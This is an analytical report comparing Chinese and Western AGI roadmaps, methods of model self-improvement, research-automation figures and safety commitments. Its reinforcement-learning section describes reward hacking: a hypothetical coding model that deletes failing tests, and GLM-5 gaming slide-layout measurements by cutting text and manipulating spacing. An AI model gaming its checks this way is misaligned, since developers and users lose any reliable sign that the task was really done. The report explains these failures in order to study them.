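The main drawback of not publishing a roadmap is that other people may write it instead. TechNode's four-step sequence for DeepSeek summarizes an IT Home report on a transcript that the company has not confirmed. Learning appears there as the third step, whereas ChinaTalk's fuller account treats it as the central problem. DeepSeek could correct the impression by publishing its own version, but it would then have a public roadmap to defend.

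It is less clear that silence makes it harder to raise money. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026 and raised US$7 billion, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* gives the valuation as roughly US$52 billion. Investors put in this money after Liang had apparently told them that he did not know how to achieve continual learning. A company can evidently raise a large sum without a public roadmap. However, DeepSeek had already released R1, and a company with a weaker record might need to show investors a more definite plan.

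Those investors had also heard Liang explain his plans for four hours, unlike customers, outside researchers and governments, who have the most to lose from a company's silence. A government that wants to know whether DeepSeek intends to automate its own research has to rely on a leak. Published levels would help only if they were specific. MiniMax's levels show that the company expects models to help build their successors, but they do not specify how much of that work a model must do, or with how much human supervision, to reach L4.

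## How a model would improve itself

MiniMax expects models to help build their successors, Zhipu has included a level for self-learning in its roadmap, and the last stage of Alibaba's roadmap is self-iteration. These descriptions cover at least four processes, and a company can be far along in one before it has started another. For example, reinforcement learning is already routine, while continual learning is an unsolved research problem.

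| Process | Source of feedback | What changes | What people still do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | An automatic check of each attempt | The model's parameters | Choose tasks and write checks | The model passes the check without doing the task |
| Self-play | A check of answers to problems that a model has set | The parameters of the model that sets the problems and the one that solves them | Choose the kind of problem and supply the check | Problems become trivial, impossible or wrongly marked |
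| Continual learning from use | Corrections and results from real work | Parameters or stored notes | Decide which experience is worth learning from | New lessons damage old abilities |
| AI-assisted development | Experiments on the next model | Training data, code or architecture | Set goals, approve changes and pay for experiments | A change works in a small test but not at full scale |

### Reinforcement learning with an automatic check

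The model receives a problem *x* and writes an attempt *y*. A checker gives the attempt a reward *r*, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average reward over many problems and attempts:

*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)]

The training program can't calculate how a small change in θ would alter the checker's verdict, so it changes the probability of each attempt instead. If the model makes *K* attempts at a problem, the simplest version of this *policy-gradient* method moves the parameters in the direction

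(1/*K*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *r̄* is the average reward of the *K* attempts, *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to attempt *i*, and ∇ log *π* is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Take four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average |
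|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 340 + 68 = 418 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "About 400" | 0 | −0.25 |

Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so training discourages the correct first step, 340, in the second and third attempts. But the successful attempt also starts with that step, so the step's total score is still positive (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25). Over many problems, training encourages useful steps and discourages harmful ones, although no one has graded the individual steps.

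If all four attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a paper by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, the model made 32 attempts at each problem in its reasoning stage. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but the chance rises to 97 per cent if it solves the problem 10 per cent of the time.

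Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve. This is a sensible way to catch up, but a company with the world's best model could not use it, because it would have no stronger model to show which unsolved problems were within reach.

A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. Suppose a coding model attempts a real repair 99 per cent of the time and succeeds in 30 per cent of those attempts. In the other 1 per cent it deletes the failing test, which always earns the reward of 1. A repair attempt then earns 0.300 on average, slightly below the overall average of 0.307, while deleting the test earns far more than either. Training will make the model delete the test more often unless real repairs start succeeding almost every time or someone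 fixes the check.

Zhipu had a milder version of this problem when it trained GLM-5 to make slides. Part of the reward depended on measurements of the finished layout, and the model learned to cut off long text and manipulate the spacing. Engineers then changed the rendering program to close the loopholes. By the end, 92 per cent of pages had the correct 16:9 shape, up from 40 per cent. Human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5 per cent of comparisons. This is better evidence of improvement, because the model could not manipulate the judges' assessments.

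### GLM-5's asynchronous training

Agents are harder to train in this way because their tasks vary so much in length. If 31 attempts take five minutes and the last takes an hour, most of the chips wait for 55 minutes before training can continue. GLM-5's asynchronous method avoids the wait by separating the chips that run the model from those that train it:

1. One set of chips runs the model and collects its attempts without stopping.
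2. When enough attempts have accumulated, the system sends them as a batch to the other set.
3. Those chips update the parameters.
4. After a fixed number of updates, they send the new parameters back to the chips that run the model.

A long attempt can therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. But the policy-gradient formula assumes that the current model wrote the attempt, so Zhipu corrects each token by the ratio

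ρ = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it.

Training multiplies the token's contribution by the ratio ρ if ρ lies within set limits and ignores the token otherwise. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, which Zhipu used for a similar purpose in the reasoning stage, a token whose probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 has a weight of 1.1. If its probability has instead fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, the ratio is 0.6 and training ignores the token.

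Zhipu also discards an entire attempt if the oldest version of the model that worked on it is too far behind the current one. It removes attempts that failed because the test environment crashed, since a crash doesn't show that the model made a bad decision. For software engineering alone, the company built more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

These techniques make better use of the chips, but the learning signal still comes from checks outside the model. People also supplied much of the material. Zhipu developed some of the questions with annotation companies and added answers by human experts, because a model trained only on model-written answers tends to become wordy and formulaic. This gives some reason to doubt that a model can learn entirely from itself.

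### Self-play

In self-play, a model both sets problems and solves them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, tried this with short computer programs in *Absolute Zero*. A language model wrote a program and an input, and a computer ran the program to find the output. The same model then had to work out the output from the program and input, or the input from the program and output. In a third type of problem, it saw several inputs and outputs and had to write the program.

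The solver earned a reward for each correct answer. The problem-setter earned 1 − *p*, where *p* was the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver never succeeded. A problem that the solver got right a quarter of the time therefore earned the setter 0.75. This pushed the setter towards problems that were hard but still solvable.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its average score on mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, though this stage of training used no human-written problems. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points and the coding average by 5.0, so practice on programs evidently helped with mathematics too. But the model had already learned from a lot of human code and mathematics in pre-training, and part of the gain may have come from self-play making it better at using what it already knew.

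A computer can always determine what one of these programs does. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) used mathematics questions without an automatic check of this kind and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Scores improved, but the proportion of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds as the questions became harder. Majority voting removes scattered mistakes, but if six attempts out of ten make the same error, training rewards that error.

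Tang Jie hopes that self-play will let AIs create new knowledge routinely. These experiments make that plausible for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a computer can check the results. They offer much less support for it in fields such as economics, where results can't be checked automatically.

### Continual learning from use

If every interaction fine-tuned the model, as Eddie Wu imagined, some feedback would be immediate, such as a programmer's correction, but much of it would be late or misleading. A customer might thank the model for tax advice that the authorities find to be wrong two years later, and training on those thanks would have reinforced the error.

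Training on good feedback can still damage a model's old abilities. The simplest case is a model with one parameter, *w*, that predicts *y* = *wx*. One customer's records fit *w* = 2 and another's fit *w* = 3. Training on the second customer's records moves *w* to 3, which makes every prediction for the first customer 50 per cent too high. A large model can learn both patterns, but different tasks share many of its parameters, so training on one still interferes somewhat with the others.

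Zhipu had this problem with GLM-5, because training for one purpose after another eroded earlier skills. Its remedy was a final round of *distillation*, in which saved copies of the model from earlier stages acted as teachers. For each token that the current model writes, the training signal is

log(teacher's probability / current model's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2 (about 0.69), and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −0.69. Zhipu could use this method because it knew which skills it wanted to restore and had kept the old copies of the model and their training problems. A model that learned from thousands of customers every day would need a similar repair after each update, and somebody would have to choose which abilities to protect.

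A developer can keep a model from forgetting by leaving its parameters unchanged and giving it a file of notes. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team told the AGI-Next roundtable that the results had often been disappointing. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that such a memory only recalls what he has done, and that a model doesn't seem very smart just because it uses his name every time.

Privacy limits the supply of experience as well. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposed at the same roundtable that large general models work with small specialised ones that remain close to the data. A hospital could then improve its own model without sending patients' records to the developer, but it would still need to find out whether the model's advice had been good.

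### AI systems that build the next model

AI can also help engineer a model, such as by preparing data, writing training code or proposing a new architecture. Zhipu reported in *GLM-5* that it gave a coding agent a technical web page and asked it to write a task based on the page, with tests. The agent then ran a validation program on its own work and revised the task until it passed. Other agents built thousands of tasks from human-made examples and checked them against human-written rules.

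A task that passes validation may still teach a model nothing useful, so Zhipu filtered its search questions further. It removed questions that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts, and those that an early agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent rejected questions with inconsistent evidence or more than one correct answer. Yet Zhipu took strict measures to keep AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science data for pre-training. Its engineers seem to trust material written by models mainly when it can be tested.

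Models can do some of that testing where no simple program can. Zhipu had Anthropic's Claude click through websites that GLM-5 had built and evaluate them. Claude agreed with human experts on 94 per cent of 130 items, and most of the disagreements concerned visual quality. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with models being better at judging whether a button works than whether a page looks good.

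Zhipu and Alibaba have since claimed more direct examples. Zhipu says an agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers write faster chip routines, and Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training for 33 cycles. Both are examples of AI-assisted development, although Alibaba's cycles also drew on user feedback. Neither company has reported a model designing a successor on its own.

Architectures are harder to improve in this way because feedback is slow. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), it is expensive to test whether a change to pre-training will work at scale, while an agent can cheaply try one change after another to prompts and the software around a model. An agent that tests one prompt a minute could try more than 1,400 in a day, but if each test needs a two-week training run, it could run only about 26 a year on one set of chips.

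Chips may limit self-improvement more in China than in the United States. Lin estimated that American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and said they put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while the team at Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet delivery commitments. Alibaba has since increased its spending, but running better research agents would still take chips it needs to serve customers.

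People can also be the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. If writing code takes 60 hours of a 100-hour project and AI does it ten times as fast, the project still takes 46 hours, which is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 40 hours of work would remain.

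### Disagreement at AGI-Next

Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher, told the January 2026 roundtable that autonomous learning was already happening. He distinguished a chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding system that becomes familiar with a company's code, and a system that masters a new science as a doctoral student would. Each needs its own data and measure of success, so he considered autonomous learning a problem of data and tasks rather than method.

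His present-day examples were ChatGPT, which used conversations to improve its style; Claude, which had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project; and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which retrained its models every few hours on new user data. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

Yao's examples show how broad the term is. ChatGPT and Cursor learn from use, but their developers decide what to train on and when. When Claude writes code, it changes the software around the model but not the model's parameters. Yao made a similar distinction when he described an AI system as a model plus a codebase. He was right that AI already helps improve AI, but his examples are weak evidence that a model can direct its own learning.

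Tang Jie was "very confident" that 2026 would bring a major new paradigm, perhaps in continual learning or memory. His argument was partly economic. More data and more reinforcement learning still produced gains, but at a rising cost, and he thought this would lead to a method that got more intelligence from the same investment. He added that universities now had enough chips to take part in the search.

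High costs give researchers a reason to look for a better method, but they don't determine when anyone will find one. The progress Zhipu reported in August 2026 came mainly from longer reinforcement learning and from agents that helped with engineering, both of which already existed when Tang spoke.

Lin was more cautious. He thought a breakthrough in memory would take at least another year and that progress seemed sudden only because people noticed it suddenly. But he also believed that agents would have to evolve as they worked, since a long assignment usually begins with very general instructions. Most environments for agents were still inside computers. Lin pointed out that in drug development, someone still has to run physical experiments to get feedback, and he hoped that AI would eventually direct robots to run them. This is a more practical version of the access to the physical world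 that Wu demanded for Alibaba's third stage.

### When improvement sustains itself

A model that helps to improve itself once may help less the next time. Let the first round add *g* points to its score, and let each later gain be a fraction *k* of the one before. If *k* is below 1, the total gain approaches

*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *k*).

With a first gain of 10 points and *k* = 0.5, the model gains 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. With *k* = 0.9, it approaches 100. If *k* is 1, every round adds 10 points and the total grows without limit. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* states that research by agents sustains itself under this last condition, when each generation, without human input, improves the next by more than the generation before did.

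The formula depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- **The fraction *k* stays the same.** It might fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise as the model becomes a better researcher.
- **Nobody adds people, chips or data.** In reality companies add all three, so progress can continue even when *k* is low.
- **A point always means the same thing.** On a test with a maximum of 100, the last five points may be much harder to gain than the first five, and no model can gain more than 100.
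- **Time doesn't matter.** If the first round takes eight months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole series finishes within 16 months. Progress could then be very fast for a while even though its total was limited.

A total gain alone is not enough to determine *k*. Alibaba's five-point total gain for Qwen3.8-Max, for example, does not show whether the gains grew or shrank over the 33 cycles.

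### How much AI research is already automatic

The most detailed figures on research automation come from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to fully autonomous work (AL5). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where Claude does large parts under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

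IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to make the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to be only measurement error. The exact figure is much less certain because Anthropic's own model did the grading and may share the blind spots of the model it graded. The index also measures how staff divide the work, not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not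 there yet".

OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September, when it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. "Intern" is a fair description, because people still direct the system and set the research priorities. Like Anthropic, OpenAI measured its own success.

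Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether feedback of this kind is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more researchers or chips. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general ability of models, and *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. The feedback works as follows:

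1. A model one point higher on the index makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
2. A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1 per cent.
3. A 1 per cent increase in efficiency raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.

For one point to lead to at least one more, the first effect must be at least about 15 per cent, because 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported productivity to estimate this effect at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, so one point leads to only about 0.6 of another. If 0.6 is used as *k* in the simple formula, a 10-point improvement would grow to roughly 25 points in the long run, which is a large gain but not a self-sustaining acceleration.

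The result is sensitive to the second step, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the other values unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If research effort has instead grown fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. Faster growth in effort is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

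Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and note that the 9 per cent appears to be rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of them called the estimates in an earlier version "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A reasonable best guess is that improvement is not yet self-sustaining, but these numbers are too uncertain to rule out that it will be in the near future.

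Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce the superintelligence that Wu expects from his third stage. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A model could keep getting better at optimising training code, which a computer can test in minutes, without improving similarly at running a factory or developing a drug. Some parts of the work also have a limit. A chip routine that already runs at 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency can at most double in speed.

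## How the Chinese roadmaps compare with those of Western developers

Zhipu's levels began as a variant of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind produced the most carefully defined Western levels, which rank systems by how well they perform compared with people. Unlike Eddie Wu in his roadmap for Alibaba, DeepMind does not explain how a system would get from one level to the next.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

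*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. *Generality* is the range of tasks the system can do to that standard. A narrow system does one task or a limited set, and a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

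| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing tasks inside a computing system |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
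| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The examples date from September 2023. AlphaFold outperforms the world's best scientists at predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acids. It does not fit well on OpenAI's scale, because it can aid in invention (level 4) even though it cannot hold a conversation (level 1).

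A general system's level depends on its minimum performance across "most" tasks. Suppose a model reaches the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 20th on one. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Competent if it means nine in ten. Morris and colleagues expected the right proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, and did not give an exact number.

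DeepMind's paper has a separate scale for autonomy. At level 0 a person does everything, and at level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4 it is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert. A more capable system makes more of these roles possible, but people still choose among them. For example, a hospital might have a model that outperforms 90 per cent of the relevant professionals at most intellectual work, and let it give an opinion only when a doctor asks. DeepMind would call that an Expert AGI working as a consultant. On Wu's roadmap, the model would still be in the stage of emergent intelligence if it could not act on its own at all, however good its opinions were.

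The roadmaps also differ in what they mean by "agent". OpenAI puts agents at level 3, directly after reasoning. Morris and colleagues thought a fully autonomous agent would probably need Exceptional AGI or ASI, since it has to work without continuous oversight and know when to consult a person. The closest Chinese equivalent is Autonomous AI, the last step of Zhipu's August 2026 ladder, which must judge whether its own outputs are correct.

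DeepMind's levels are useful for comparing definitions of AGI. According to the paper, OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, best matches Exceptional AGI, while many other definitions match Competent AGI. Zhipu's two definitions would be far apart on this scale. Zhang Peng's "average human performance" falls a little below Competent AGI, because the average person is worse at most skills than the average person who has learned them. The "sum total of human intelligence" in the company's financial results would be ASI or beyond.

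According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework treats generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees instead. The objection is fair, because a model that can do law, accounting and medicine but no mathematics is far more general than AlphaFold, even if it is not general enough for AGI, and two categories cannot record that difference.

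*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several ways of defining AGI, rates DeepMind highly for stating exactly how it treats generality and autonomy. Its main criticism is that DeepMind has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, so it can revise both at its own discretion. So far DeepMind has renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso". Zhipu is equally free to revise its roadmap and has made bolder changes.

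### Western milestones since 2023

In March 2026 Google DeepMind added a profile of abilities to its levels. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception;
- generation, which includes producing speech, text and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking;
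- executive functions, such as planning;
- problem solving;
- social cognition.

Evaluators would test a system on each faculty and find the percentage of people it outperforms.

A profile shows a model's weaknesses. For example, a system might outperform 99 per cent of people in nine faculties but only 20 per cent in memory. It could still rank high among the 2023 levels if few of the chosen tasks depended on memory, but the newer framework would show a significant weakness. Profiles are a good answer to the problem Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI raised when he said that models beat nearly everyone in one field at a time.

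The comparison group has also changed, from adults with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This can raise a model's percentile considerably. If one adult in 20 reads Finnish, and a model translates it better than a fifth of those readers, the model is at the 20th percentile of skilled adults but outperforms 96 per cent of all adults. The effect should be smaller for a faculty such as attention, which everyone uses.

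OpenAI's newer milestones concern only research. The company plans to follow its "automated research intern" of September 2026 with an automated researcher. These goals overlap with the five levels but do not replace them. An intern that runs experiments for days is an agent, while a researcher with good ideas of its own would be an innovator. Anthropic's index of research automation is similarly narrow. It measures something close to what Wu calls self-iteration, but it does not measure overall progress towards AGI, since a system could reach the top of the scale and still do legal work poorly.

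### What each step measures

The table below uses Zhipu's December 2024 levels, which Zhang Fan presented alongside OpenAI's. Numbers in brackets are levels or stages. "No equivalent" means no level or stage measures the feature, even if the company has discussed it elsewhere.

| What a step measures | Zhipu | Alibaba | StepFun | OpenAI | DeepMind (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Language (1), complex problems (2), tool use (3), beyond human ability (5) | Conversation and reasoning (1), tool use and programming (2), surpassing people (3) | Simulating the world; summarising the world | Conversation (1), reasoning (2), aiding invention (4) | Performance against skilled adults (1–5), for narrow or general tasks |
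| Learning method | Self-learning (4) | Learning from people (1), self-iteration (3) | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent, but a general system must be able to learn new skills |
| Autonomy | No equivalent | Acting towards goals that people set (2) | Exploring the world by acting in it | Acting for a user for several days (3) | Separate scale (0–5) |
| Data source | No equivalent | Recorded human knowledge (1), raw physical data (3) | Text, images and sound (simulating); sensor data (exploring), going by Jiang's examples | No equivalent | No equivalent |
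| Social role | No equivalent | Assisting people (2) | No equivalent | Doing the work of an organisation (5) | No equivalent among the levels; the autonomy scale covers roles such as consultant |

The clearest similarity between the Chinese and Western roadmaps is the sequence from language through reasoning to tools. Zhipu and OpenAI give each step its own level, although OpenAI's third level requires days of independent work and Zhipu's requires only tool use. Alibaba covers the same steps in two stages. StepFun does not follow the sequence, because Jiang Daxin illustrated his last stage with a reasoning model and said that all three stages were advancing at once. DeepMind's roadmap has no such sequence, since a system can improve at any task in any order.

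KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) compared Wu's roadmap to DeepMind's levels, which also end in superhuman ability. The two have little else in common. Wu describes how AI learns and what it does for people, whereas DeepMind ranks AI systems' performance and deliberately ignores how they achieved it.

### Differences between countries and between companies

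Zhipu and Alibaba name self-improvement as a step in their roadmaps, unlike OpenAI and DeepMind. But OpenAI's planned AI researcher and Anthropic's research index show that Western developers are just as interested in it. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level faster. Burnell and colleagues add that AI should be capable of continual learning.

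Chinese companies also disagree about where self-improvement belongs. StepFun's 2024 stages omit it, although 青山 reported that the company's models had progressed from imitation to reinforcement learning by February 2025. Shanghai-based MiniMax includes it in the innovator level it shares with OpenAI. The difference probably has more to do with the purpose of each list than with nationality. Wu wanted to explain how AI would surpass people, and his explanation is self-iteration. DeepMind wanted to record how capable a system is, which doesn't require a theory of how it improves.

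Chinese companies are also not alone in ending their roadmaps with ASI. DeepMind put ASI at the top of its table two years before Wu's keynote. OpenAI's upper levels arguably describe superintelligence too, an objection that *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* raised.

Alibaba was unusual in making ASI its goal. KrASIA reported that Wu had built the company's strategy around ASI instead of AGI, whereas the DeepMind paper uses ASI to name a category that might stay empty. Few other Chinese developers have gone as far. MiniMax has rejected the aim of becoming a super-intelligent machine, and StepFun does not mention surpassing people in its last stage. Zhipu comes closest, because its level 5 lies beyond human ability. Even so, Tang Jie named AGI as the next step when he told staff in July 2026 that "anything short of the summit is failure", as The Standard quoted him.

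Companies in both China and the United States disagree about whether AI needs data from the physical world. Wu and Jiang think it does, while Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek calls world models irrelevant to higher intelligence. In the United States, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs agrees with Jiang. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) contrasts language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn the statistical structure of space and time. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes similar work in many areas of AI.

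Morris and colleagues took a middle position: they did not require physical tasks for AGI, but accepted that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge for some intellectual tasks. A company's business seems to predict its view better than its country does. StepFun puts models in phones and cars, Alibaba rents out the cloud storage that manufacturers would use for their data, and World Labs sells software that generates 3D worlds. Zhipu and DeepSeek, which either have no step for physical data or give world models low priority, concentrate on coding.

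OpenAI's last level, *organizations*, is missing from Zhipu's 2024 version and from the roadmaps of Alibaba and StepFun. But MiniMax kept it as the "group CEO", and Zhipu's 2025 presentation ended with "collective intelligence". DeepMind's framework has no such level because it compares systems with individual adults. A system could write better contracts and software than any person and still be bad at coordinating 500 copies of itself on one project.

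### Safety thresholds

Reaching a step on an AGI ladder does not usually oblige a developer to do anything. Morris and colleagues list risks that might appear at each level, such as widespread job losses with Expert AGI, but do not specify safeguards that a developer must have ready. Western companies put those in separate safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as protocols for testing models for severe risks and limiting those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability. Under such a framework, a company might need stronger security for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether the model was at OpenAI's level 2 or level 4. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a model can be dangerous in one field long before it is generally capable. Morris and colleagues give the example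 of a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MLex (2025) reported that signatories had to publish a safety framework, define when a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, refrain from developing or deploying a model. MiniMax joined later. Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, and StepFun is not listed as a signatory in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

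Zhipu does not seem to have published the framework it promised. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed one as published, with implementation in progress, but this was probably a mistake. METR lists Zhipu among the signatories without a framework, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found none from Zhipu or Alibaba. Tang Jie made security governance a priority the following month, so Zhipu may have published something since. The index does not cover StepFun.

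Alibaba and Zhipu did sign a Chinese agreement, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). StepFun was not among the first 17 signatories. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, test models before release and define their own "realistic safety risk baselines". The agreement has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to stop if safeguards prove inadequate.

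Western frameworks are more detailed, but they bind their companies less than they once did. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, and Zhipu's and Alibaba's a D−. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grade. Zhipu did answer and received the same grade.

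### Why the roadmaps resemble one another

Zhang Fan mentioned OpenAI's scale when he introduced Zhipu's, so Zhipu certainly borrowed from OpenAI. MiniMax almost certainly did too. Its top two levels match OpenAI's and describe systems that did not exist yet, so MiniMax could not have derived them from existing products alone.

It is harder to tell how much more of Zhipu's thinking came from OpenAI. Tsinghua KEG, a research group at Tsinghua University, prepared slides on Zhipu's ChatGLM models for a conference in May 2024, two months before the press reported OpenAI's levels. A diagram labelled "Our Plan since 2019" combines reasoning, short-term and long-term memory, decision-making and "unconscious" learning with feedback from the real world. It also includes the distinction between System 1 and System 2, which Zhang Fan used again that December. The label may overstate how much of the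 plan existed in 2019, but the slides make it likely that Zhipu's interest in self-learning was its own, and OpenAI's scale has no self-learning level to copy.

Shared technical experience is the simplest explanation for why Alibaba's roadmap resembles OpenAI's. By September 2025 everyone in the industry had seen chatbots, then reasoning models such as o1, then the first useful agents. A company describing this history would put language and reasoning before tool use even if it had never read another company's roadmap. It would have less to go on for systems that did not exist yet. This would explain why Wu's stages overlap with OpenAI's levels up to agents and then diverge.

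Experience explains the order of Zhipu's levels less well. Its slides from May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1, show an agent that changes a phone's display settings on request. Zhipu was working on tool use before it had a reasoning model comparable to o1, yet it puts reasoning at level 2 and tools at level 3, just as OpenAI puts reasoners before agents. Zhipu may have chosen this order because its early agents were unreliable and better ones needed better reasoning. Even so, the matching order is some further evidence of borrowing.

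Companies have a reason to present AGI as a series of stages, because they want to attract investors and customers. The best position to claim is below the top, where a company has made enough progress to be credible but most of the value is still to come. OpenAI put itself at level 1 and close to level 2, Zhipu said it was attempting level 4 of five, and Wu put the industry in the second of three stages. Optimism about the route also helps. Jiang said in May 2025 that the path to AGI was clearer than ever, as Zhang reported for TMTPost. Wu said much the same about ASI in a speech four months later, and Alibaba's shares rose that day.

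The audience does not explain the choice of steps, though, since investors would probably have been just as happy with a stage for robots as with one for self-learning. It also does not explain the DeepMind paper, which is written for researchers and policymakers. OpenAI's scale is a mixed case, because the company showed it to employees first but, according to The Decoder, planned to share it more widely.

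Zhipu and MiniMax therefore probably borrowed their numbered levels from Western developers, while Alibaba's roadmap probably resembles OpenAI's because both companies watched the same technology develop. StepFun evidently watched it too, since all three products that Jiang used to illustrate its stages were American, but those stages do not closely resemble any Western developer's.

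## How to tell whether a stage has been reached

In August 2026 Zhipu told investors that it had completed the Coding step of its newest ladder. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's newest model at the time, completed only 34.5 per cent of the tasks on Code Bench, the company's own coding benchmark. Zhipu had not specified which programs a model must be able to write or how often it must succeed, so this score doesn't contradict its claim.

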